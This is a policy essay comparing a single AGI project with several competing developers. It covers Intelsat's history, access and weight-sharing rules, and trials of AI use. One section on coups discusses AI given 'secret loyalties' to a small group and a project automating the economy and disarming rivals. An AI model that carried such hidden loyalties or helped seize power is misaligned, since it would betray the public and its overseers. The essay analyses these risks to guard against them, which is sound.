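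Intelsat charged the same rate everywhere for the same type of service, and busy routes helped pay for quiet ones. A rival could have undercut it on the busy routes and left it with the quiet ones, so the treaty let the members object to any new system that would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". The members still approved several regional systems. In 1984 President Reagan decided that the United States needed competing systems, and the first private American rival launched a satellite in 1988, the same year that undersea fibre-optic cables arrived. By 1999 Intelsat owned only 17 of more than 200 commercial communications satellites.

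Competitors complained that Intelsat's immunity from lawsuits and its tax exemptions made it hard to challenge, according to *Telecommunications* (Hecker 2005), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office. In many countries, the part-owner of Intelsat also decided whether a competitor could enter the market. Governments that owned shares in an AGI project would have the same conflict of interest whenever a new developer asked permission to train a model.

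Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and because it charged a uniform rate, poor countries got the same cuts. Forethought thinks prices in poor countries would otherwise have been much higher. This is a good argument for combining competition with an equal-treatment rule, since the cuts reached many people the competitors weren't trying to serve.

The combination didn't last. Rich countries lost interest in the organisation, and it became a private company in 2001. A smaller treaty body, ITSO, remained to oversee the company's public duties. "Lifeline" contracts, open to 69 countries with low incomes or few telephones, stopped the company from raising their prices before 2013. Katkin pointed out that costs were likely to keep falling, so those countries could miss out on cuts that everyone else received. A price freeze would be close to useless for AI. If the market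 price for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a customer with a frozen price pays a hundred times the market price after two years.

Katkin expected the company's commitments to survive even a bankruptcy. They formally survived, but ITSO could do little to enforce them. In ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025), its director general complained that Intelsat, which pays ITSO's budget, had decided for itself how much to pay. ITSO started arbitration in late 2019, but Intelsat's bankruptcy prevented a final judgment. The lifeline contract had ended at least three years before the director general wrote. This is only ITSO's account, and ITSO wants more money. Poor countries also did not necessarily lose their service, because many could probably buy it from other operators by then.

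The satellite company SES bought Intelsat in July 2025. ITSO (2026) still lists global coverage, lifeline service and non-discriminatory access among SES's duties. The American regulator confirmed that these duties bind the new owner, according to ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025), which also raises the possibility of penalties for breaking them. It would have been better to introduce penalties in 2001, when Intelsat was privatized. A body overseeing an AI project should be able to impose penalties from the start and should have a budget that the project can't withhold.

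Another of ITSO's powers is worth copying. Since 2017, if the company gives up or misuses certain frequencies that belong to the member states, another operator can take them over by accepting the same public duties. The AI equivalent would be a right to transfer a project's weights and data centres to a new operator, which would punish the managers without cutting off customers.

### Rules for several developers

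Forethought suggests two rules for a market in which one developer pulls ahead of the others. The leader would have to sell cheap API access to models close to its best, and sell other AGI developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Each developer would still train and sell its own models, while a regulator would set the terms. Forethought gives each rule only a line and doesn't estimate its effects, so the calculations below are rough attempts to do so.

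Requiring API access would shorten the lag between the leader's internal models and those the public can use only if the regulator knew what the internal models could do, so inspectors would need to see them. If the rule only required access to a model close to the best one on sale, the leader could comply while keeping everything newer to itself.

A price limit is fairly safe when the leader is a monopolist. In the worked example, a monopolist that must charge 40 instead of 60 sells 60 units and keeps 900 after training costs, compared with 1,300 before. It can easily pay for its next model, though the reward for getting ahead is smaller. A limit is riskier with three close rivals, who already charge 40. If the regulator set it at 33, each would earn about 290 above its running costs, less than the 300 that training costs, and one would have to leave the market. This suggests applying the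 limit only to a developer with a long lead.

A low price also doesn't add computing power. If the leader has only enough chips to supply 40 units and must charge a price of 40, customers will want 60 units, and the leader will choose whom to turn away. The regulator would need a rule for dividing the limited supply, such as reserving some of it for small customers.

The weight rule would do little in today's market because people can already download models that are less than a year behind the most advanced ones. Belfield thinks the largest training runs could use 10,000 times more computing by 2030 than GPT-4 did in 2022, or about ten times more every two years. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the cost of reaching a given ability halves every eight months, which adds a factor of eight over two years. Together, these trends amount to about 80-fold progress in two years, or ninefold in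 one, so a tenfold gap is roughly a year of progress.

The rule would matter much more if AI began to speed up AI research. A leader that made a year's progress in a month would have to sell weights that were only about a month old. Rivals would still be a factor of ten behind in effective computing, but they couldn't fall further back as long as the leader had trained a model of that size. Developers don't train a model of every size, so if the leader's last two models were 50-fold apart, its rivals would get the weaker one and be a factor of 50 behind.

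Selling weights could avoid much duplicated spending. Suppose one of the three developers trains a model for 300 and sells the weights to the other two for 100 each. They still compete, so users still buy 60 units at 40, but the three together keep 900 instead of 300. But if the regulator set the price of the weights at 10, every developer would rather wait for another to train the model. More companies would also have to guard the weights. Since only AGI developers could buy them, the public would benefit only through what those companies sold.

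In their Brookings proposal, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) want Congress or the states to forbid AI developers from unjustly discriminating between customers in price, speed or quality. A developer couldn't cut off a customer for competing with it, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, or use customers' data to copy their products. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare these rules with the old duties of railway, telegraph and telephone companies to serve everyone fairly. The European Union already has similar rules for large digital platforms, but the Commission recently decided against extending them to generative AI.

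This rule would help start-ups more than it would help the public directly, because a developer could still charge everyone a high price or withhold a model from everyone. But a developer that put a new model in its own programming tool might have to offer it to competing tools on the same day. The developer could respond by delaying both releases, though it would lose sales if it had close rivals.

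The word "unjust" would be difficult to interpret. In a case like OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor, a court would have to decide whether distrust of the new owner was the real reason. Student discounts should presumably stay legal, since a monopolist might not serve poorer users without them. The proposal would probably reduce investment modestly, because developers would gain less from building their own applications but could still charge what they liked.

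A non-discrimination law would be even more useful with a single project, whose customers couldn't go anywhere else.

### Would a single project keep its promises?

Forethought objects to resale because a single project would share access as a matter of policy, while competing developers share it to survive. This objection applies to all the single-project designs. Forethought also asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became hugely powerful.

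Intelsat's later history supports the objection. ITSO spent years trying to enforce a signed contract against Intelsat, an ordinary satellite company, and an AGI project would be much harder to hold to its terms. When developers compete, a customer who dislikes one developer's price can switch to another the same day, without having to prove anything to anyone.

Broad access under competition can end too. One developer may get so far ahead that it no longer needs customers, several may merge, or a government may stop them all from selling, as American officials partly did in June 2026. Competition gives developers a reason to sell but doesn't entitle customers to buy. Forethought's remedies for a runaway leader, the API and weight rules, are also policies. Once one developer is far enough ahead, users depend on the government for access under either arrangement.

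Policies can also last a long time. Intelsat kept its uniform rate for about thirty years, through six changes of American president. A treaty with over a hundred members was presumably harder to abandon than an ordinary regulation. Competition and fading political interest together ended the uniform rate.

There are at least three ways to make a single project's promise harder to break. The first is a law that requires the project to supply customers and lets them sue if it doesn't. Congress could repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public, and the courts could enforce the law until then. The law would be less effective if judges deferred to the government whenever it cited national security.

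Divided ownership would help if the other owners wanted to use the models and had enough votes to require their release. MacAskill's founders could stop the United States from releasing a model but couldn't make it release one. Intelsat's owners were in a better position because they were also its customers.

Letting outsiders control a project's computing power is the most forceful option, because it doesn't depend on a court. Belfield describes chips that work properly only while somebody keeps renewing a cryptographic certificate. He suggests them as a way to stop smuggling, but allies could also use them to hold a project to its sales promises. Each month that the project refused to sell, they could renew certificates for fewer of its chips, which would be a more proportionate threat than a kill switch. Engineers would still have to develop such chips and make them secure, and whoever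 issued the certificates would become another gatekeeper who could demand favours.

The access rules have to be in place before the project is powerful. Allies have the most influence while the project still needs their chips, and Congress has the most while the project still needs its money. A government in a hurry to beat China will be tempted to leave the rules until later, when they would be much harder to impose.

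The objection is therefore right that a single project is more fragile. Its safeguards have to work all the time, while the safeguards for several developers matter mostly when competition fails. But this doesn't make every market better than every project. Hadshar and Davidson think that good and bad versions of each arrangement differ more than the two arrangements do, and the worked example supports this. With six resellers, a rule about the project's fee raises the result from 34 units to 65, while going from two rival developers to three adds only seven.

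They add that if one arrangement would turn out well, the other probably would too, because both depend heavily on how well the US government does its job. A government that couldn't hold one project to its promises might not manage to regulate three companies either. If so, the case for competition rests mainly on how much access people would get under a weak regulator, where competing sellers have a clear advantage.

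## Does wider access give people more power over their own lives?

Good rules might give almost everyone access to a strong model. Hadshar and Davidson want broad access because of what they think people could do with it. They expect future AI to let people "shape and improve their lives" on a scale never before possible, so Forethought treats poor access as a loss of power. Whether they are right depends on what people do with AI and on what AI everyone else has.

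Take a tenant whose landlord wants to raise her rent. With a good model she could understand her lease, notice that the increase breaks a local rule and write a convincing objection. But if the landlord has a much better model, she could end up worse off than when neither of them had one. And if her AI provider can close her account tomorrow without giving a reason, she has to be careful not to give it one. Her access could therefore benefit her in three ways:

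- Use: she can do things with the tool that she couldn't do before.
- Standing: she can hold her own against people with better tools.
- Exit: she can leave a supplier that treats her badly.

Wider access usually lets a person do more with AI. It strengthens her position with the people she deals with only if it narrows the gap between her and them, and it makes leaving her AI provider easier only if she can get a comparable model from another one.

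### The same tool, different opportunities

In the 1980s, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished between resources, which are what a person has, and capabilities, which are what she can really do or be if she chooses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the United Nations Development Programme has used the idea as an alternative to measuring development by income. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns gives the example of a disabled person, who needs more and different resources than an able-bodied person. Two people with the same income don't have the same freedom to travel if one of them has to buy a wheelchair and the station has no lift.

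The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for the personal, political and environmental conditions that determine how well someone can turn resources into opportunities. For the tenant, the AI subscription is the resource. Her conversion factors include how well she reads, whether she has a free evening, how well the model works in her language, and whether a tribunal will hear her case. If her city has no rules on rent, her landlord can ignore a letter written by even the best model.

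Competing developers have a commercial reason to improve some of these conditions, because an app that is easier to use or works in another widely spoken language attracts customers. But no developer earns much from adult reading classes or a tenants' tribunal. A government could pay for those under either arrangement, and it could order a single public project to support a language with few speakers at a loss. The choice between one project and several therefore affects people's resources more than their ability to use them. If lack of that ability is the main thing holding people back, the choice matters less for their lives than one would expect from differences in price and access lag.

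### What happened when researchers gave people AI

Several teams have tested this by giving AI tools to randomly chosen people. An early trial, from May to November 2023, involved 640 small-business owners in Kenya, in trades such as food, farming and car washing. Half could use WhatsApp to message a business adviser built on GPT-4. Four in five had never used a generative AI tool, according to the researchers' own account, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

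*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that giving business owners a free AI adviser had no significant average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Both groups had the same tool and seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to follow different advice.

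A trial in Argentina in late 2025 found nearly the opposite. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults an office problem to solve. Participants had to work out from several documents what was going wrong in a business, then answer an email from an imaginary boss with a proposed solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1 and some worked alone. The less educated group had finished secondary school and had either not started a degree or completed less than half of one.

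Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated ones. With an AI assistant, both groups did much better and the gap shrank by about three quarters, to 0.14. The remaining gap seems to come partly from how people used the assistant, since more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work better.

Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem and recall some details. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.17 standard deviations, but scored 0.20 below the more educated AI users. People who had relied heavily on the assistant did well on the original task even if they made little effort themselves, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard. The follow-up came immediately,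 so it can't show what people would remember a month later, but it suggests that much of the benefit disappears when people lose access.

*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas. All of them got a website with instructions and evidence for appealing their property tax, and half also got a chatbot that could answer questions about their own case. The chatbot raised the share of households that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. That is a real gain in people's ability to challenge an authority, though some of these households might otherwise have hired an agent, and filing an appeal isn't the same as winning it. The increase was smaller among less advantaged households, which Holz and colleagues treat as suggestive evidence that the chatbot widened existing gaps.

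Knowing what to use AI for can matter as much as having it. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) worked with 515 fast-growing start-ups and showed some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. They also sought about 40% less outside investment, which probably left the founders less dependent on investors. The revenue gains were largest among the best-performing 10% of firms.

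Students show a similar divide. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a trial with 318 university students, found that those from higher-ranked universities or with more prior knowledge tended to question the AI more actively and learn more from it. Students who engaged little with it learned no more than the control group, and sometimes less. (The researchers randomised access but not engagement, so stronger students might have learned more for other reasons.)

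Most schoolchildren in another trial barely used their AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on the Khan Academy website with Khanmigo, a tutor that gives hints instead of answers. In the second year, 96% of them tried it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The programme raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as the website achieves without AI. It may still be good value at roughly $15 per pupil per year, but the AI probably contributed little to the gain.

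AI seems to narrow gaps when someone else sets the task and the model can do most of it, but to widen them when people have to decide what to ask for and which advice to trust. Running one's own life involves many such decisions, so the worrying Kenyan result matters more here than the reassuring Argentine one. However, GPT-4 was a weak model by today's standards, and a modern agent that carries out a whole task might require less judgement from its user. Evidence on poorer business owners is still coming in. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes a trial of an AI mentor in Kampala, and *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera et al., 2026) describes a study with a final survey planned for 2027.

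None of these trials compares the newest model with last year's. This is a serious gap because people could probably use older models under either arrangement, and the choice between one project and several mostly affects who gets the newest ones.

### When the other side has a better model

In a small experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each got $100 and an AI agent that bought and sold personal belongings for them without further instructions. In two of the four versions of this market, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

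For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and for $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model by giving it tougher instructions.

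People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A satisfaction survey would have missed this disadvantage. Sen argued against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are, because someone who is badly treated can still be content. The experiment was a pilot among colleagues, and Anthropic benefits if people think its expensive models are worth paying for, but random assignment makes the price differences fairly believable.

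In bargaining, how much an AI agent helps someone also depends on what agent the other side has. Suppose a better agent can move the price of a used car by $500 and costs $100 to run. If only the seller has one, the buyer loses $500. If both have one, the price is the same as if neither did, and each has spent $100. Wide access to better bargaining agents mainly protects people from those who already have them, so getting access later than others can hurt someone even if her own model is improving quickly.

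Competition helps a tenant because she can usually buy the same model as her landlord. But a large property company, unlike her, can afford to run it all day on thousands of leases. A single project might leave customers more equal than a competitive market would if it sold everybody the same model at one low price and limited how much each customer could use. The largest gap would then be between the customers and whoever could use the project's internal models. If government departments could use them, somebody appealing against a tax bill could face a much stronger model than any she was allowed to use.

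### Being able to leave

Philosophers in the republican tradition think that depending on another person's goodwill is a loss of freedom in itself. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, defines freedom as "non-domination". The usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. Republican philosophers say the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave has to keep him happy. A simpler view, which defines freedom as being left alone, would count the slave as free.

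A generous AI monopoly would put its users in a milder version of that position. They might have excellent tools at low prices and still hesitate to criticise the supplier. The Argentine results make this more worrying, because people who do much better work only while they have an assistant would lose a lot if the supplier withdrew it.

A customer's ability to switch limits how much a supplier can take from it. Suppose a small accounting firm gains $30,000 a year from the best model, after paying for it, and changing suppliers costs $2,000. If a competitor sells an equally good model, the current supplier can make the firm at most $2,000 worse off before the firm would do better to leave. If a single project has the only such model, and the best alternative is an older open-weight model worth $18,000 a year to the firm, the project can take up to $14,000, which is the $12,000 difference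 in value plus the $2,000 switching cost. If the firm has no alternative, the project can take the whole $30,000. As the best models become more useful, a single supplier's power over its customers can grow even if it never raises its prices.

Switching AI providers may not stay easy. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns businesses that committing to one provider too early could lock them into a platform that doesn't suit them a year later. An agent that has learned a firm's habits and records would be even harder to replace.

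Customers also leave a developer only over things they notice. In the online discussion of Forethought's note, a critic doubted that people would abandon a developer whose AI was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its users didn't want. The critic wrote that hardly any customers seemed to care when OpenAI's safety team disappeared, and that perhaps fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that one company's AI was aligned and another's wasn't. Davidson replied that customers would personally benefit from an aligned model and could rely on a regulator or a testing institute to tell them which models were aligned. Both the critic and Davidson seem right, but Davidson's answer requires testers who can examine the models and publish their findings.

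Republican theorists accept power over people if those people can control how it is used. On this view, a legal right to service and an independent appeal would make a single project's customers freer, even without a competitive market. Customers of three companies that may each drop anyone for any reason have no such right, though a customer dropped by one can go to another. Customers are most exposed if one office controls what all three may sell and they can't challenge its decisions.

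Countries can be dependent in the same way. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that his proposed trade of data centres for guaranteed access could protect a country without its own frontier model. The American developer would promise the host country the same models as the American market. If the US government later tried to restrict exports, the developer would have a reason to object, because it would want to keep the data centre. Leicht also wants allies to make themselves necessary in other ways, such as testing and manufacturing the medicines that AI designs.

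This replaces one-sided dependence with mutual dependence, and most countries won't get any closer to independence than that. Leicht estimated that it would cost a group of countries about $500 billion in total over four years to build their own competitive frontier model. His bargain would work best with several developers, since a country could offer its electricity to whichever gave the best terms. But he pointed out that the bargain wouldn't have helped when Fable 5 went offline, because Americans lost the model too.

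### Exclusive access and coups

A group with sole access to the strongest AI might mistreat its customers, but a much larger worry is what it might do to everyone else, such as stage a coup. Coups have always needed the help of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI that could do their jobs would remove much of that protection.

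Forethought gives several reasons to think a single project would make a coup easier:

1. It could keep its most advanced systems to itself, with no Western rival pushing it to sell them.
2. Its leaders could more easily give the AI "secret loyalties", meaning hidden tendencies to serve them or some other small group, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to find out.
3. It would be closely tied to the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power to resist.

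Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the most extreme version. If AI research sped up enough, the first project to build AGI might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm other countries without a fight. It might then hand power back, perhaps by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. In republican terms, the project would be everyone's master, and people could only hope it was kind. The note describes this scenario as speculative and also lists much less extreme possibilities, such as competitors catching up quickly.

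The note's tentative conclusions complicate the case for rival companies. It concludes that if the first AGI project became a world government, it would be better for the project to belong to several democratic governments than to a private company, whose chief executive might become a dictator. It also concludes that a company's project is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government could take control of it first. Here too, rivalry protects people only while no company is far ahead.

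To prevent a coup, rivals need models about as strong as the plotters' and the freedom to act on what they find. Public access to last year's models would help less, though journalists and courts could use them to spot deception. Rivalry can also make it easier to plant secret loyalties in a model. Forethought concedes in a footnote that a chief executive in a fierce race might find it easier to justify skipping the checks that would catch such loyalties.

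A few companies could also collude. If there were only three, their chief executives could easily meet, and they might agree to keep the best models for themselves or to support the same political faction. Each could gain by exposing the others, so such a pact would be harder to hold together than a single project under one director. But a government that already directs all three companies could do much of the coordinating for them. Having several projects therefore protects well against one group acting alone, but much less well if that group includes their regulators.

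Experts take the general danger seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause different levels of harm by 2030. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or permanent authoritarian rule.

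| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if current practice continues | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation was also among the top three concerns of 23.5% of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The table somewhat supports keeping several developers and regulating them, because the experts expected precautions to reduce the danger from racing more than the danger from concentrated power. But the 95% interval for power centralisation runs from about 12% to 25%, and the experts disagreed most about risks that, like this one, have no historical record.

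Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask the experts whether one project would be worse than several. Their definition of power centralisation covers any group that gains power through AI, and the unfair distribution of benefits, so three very rich companies would count too. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks are probably more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than good forecasters do.

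### Could people just wait?

One commenter on Forethought's note thought the concern about access was misplaced, because capabilities mostly spread anyway and people could wait a few more years for them. Either Hadshar or Davidson replied that the problem was the huge imbalance of power in the meantime between people with advanced AI and people without it, rather than the late benefits, and that this imbalance could have lasting effects. The commenter answered that the risk of totalitarianism mattered far more than access. The reply to that was that a massive imbalance, even a short one, makes totalitarianism significantly more likely.

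The commenter has a point about the use people get from AI. If a better tutor or tax adviser arrives three years late, people lose three years of its help and then have it for the rest of their lives. The delay matters more to someone who needs a new medicine now. But delay can have a longer effect on people's standing relative to others, because those with early access can use it to gain lasting advantages such as land, patents, market share or political office.

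Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The group with advanced AI grows richer by 50% a year and the other by 5%. If the second group catches up in AI after three years and both then grow at the same rate, the first group stays 2.9 times as rich (1.5³ / 1.05³). If the gap lasts only six months, the first group ends up about 20% richer. The growth rates are invented, but the example shows why the length of the wait matters so much. On these numbers, a wait of four to eight months, roughly how far open-weight models trail closed ones today, would be tolerable, but a wait of a few years would not.

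Leicht made a similar argument about countries in his interview. If the country with the best models uses a lead of four to twelve months to speed up its research, the lead could compound, and a country whose models are always a few months behind would fall further behind in everything else. That depends on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody knows yet. The commenter could also fairly reply that one project might be the safer way to prevent other disasters. But their concern about totalitarianism is a reason to care who has access during the wait.

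### Influence without work

People could lose influence even if nobody seized power and everyone had good tools. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that ordinary people have power today largely because economies, governments and cultures need them. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can withhold their consent. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, these forms of pressure may weaken. Saeri and colleagues mention this argument when explaining why experts thought concentrated power would be hard to fix.

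Access to AI doesn't by itself protect a worker's income. Suppose a model can do a bookkeeper's work for a year with $500 of computing. A bookkeeper who rents the model can do her usual work in very little time, but so can everyone else, and competition will push the price of a year's bookkeeping towards $500. She can still earn a living if she has something scarce to add, such as her clients' trust. If she doesn't, she can't earn a living from bookkeeping, though she still benefits from cheap AI as a customer. The start-up trial offers a small hint of this effect on workers, because the firms that learned new uses for AI earned nearly twice as much revenue without needing more labour.

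People can keep their legal rights and property after they stop being economically useful, at least for a while. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers and taxpayers, and it's much less clear how secure anyone's rights would be in a country that didn't.

Competition between developers would do little to protect people from this kind of decline. It would make AI cheaper and might speed up the replacement of workers, while the profits went to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as chips, land and energy. A government could tax those profits and pay everyone an income, but rival companies might lobby against the tax or move abroad. A single public project could pay people a dividend directly, but they would then depend on it for their income as well as their AI tools.
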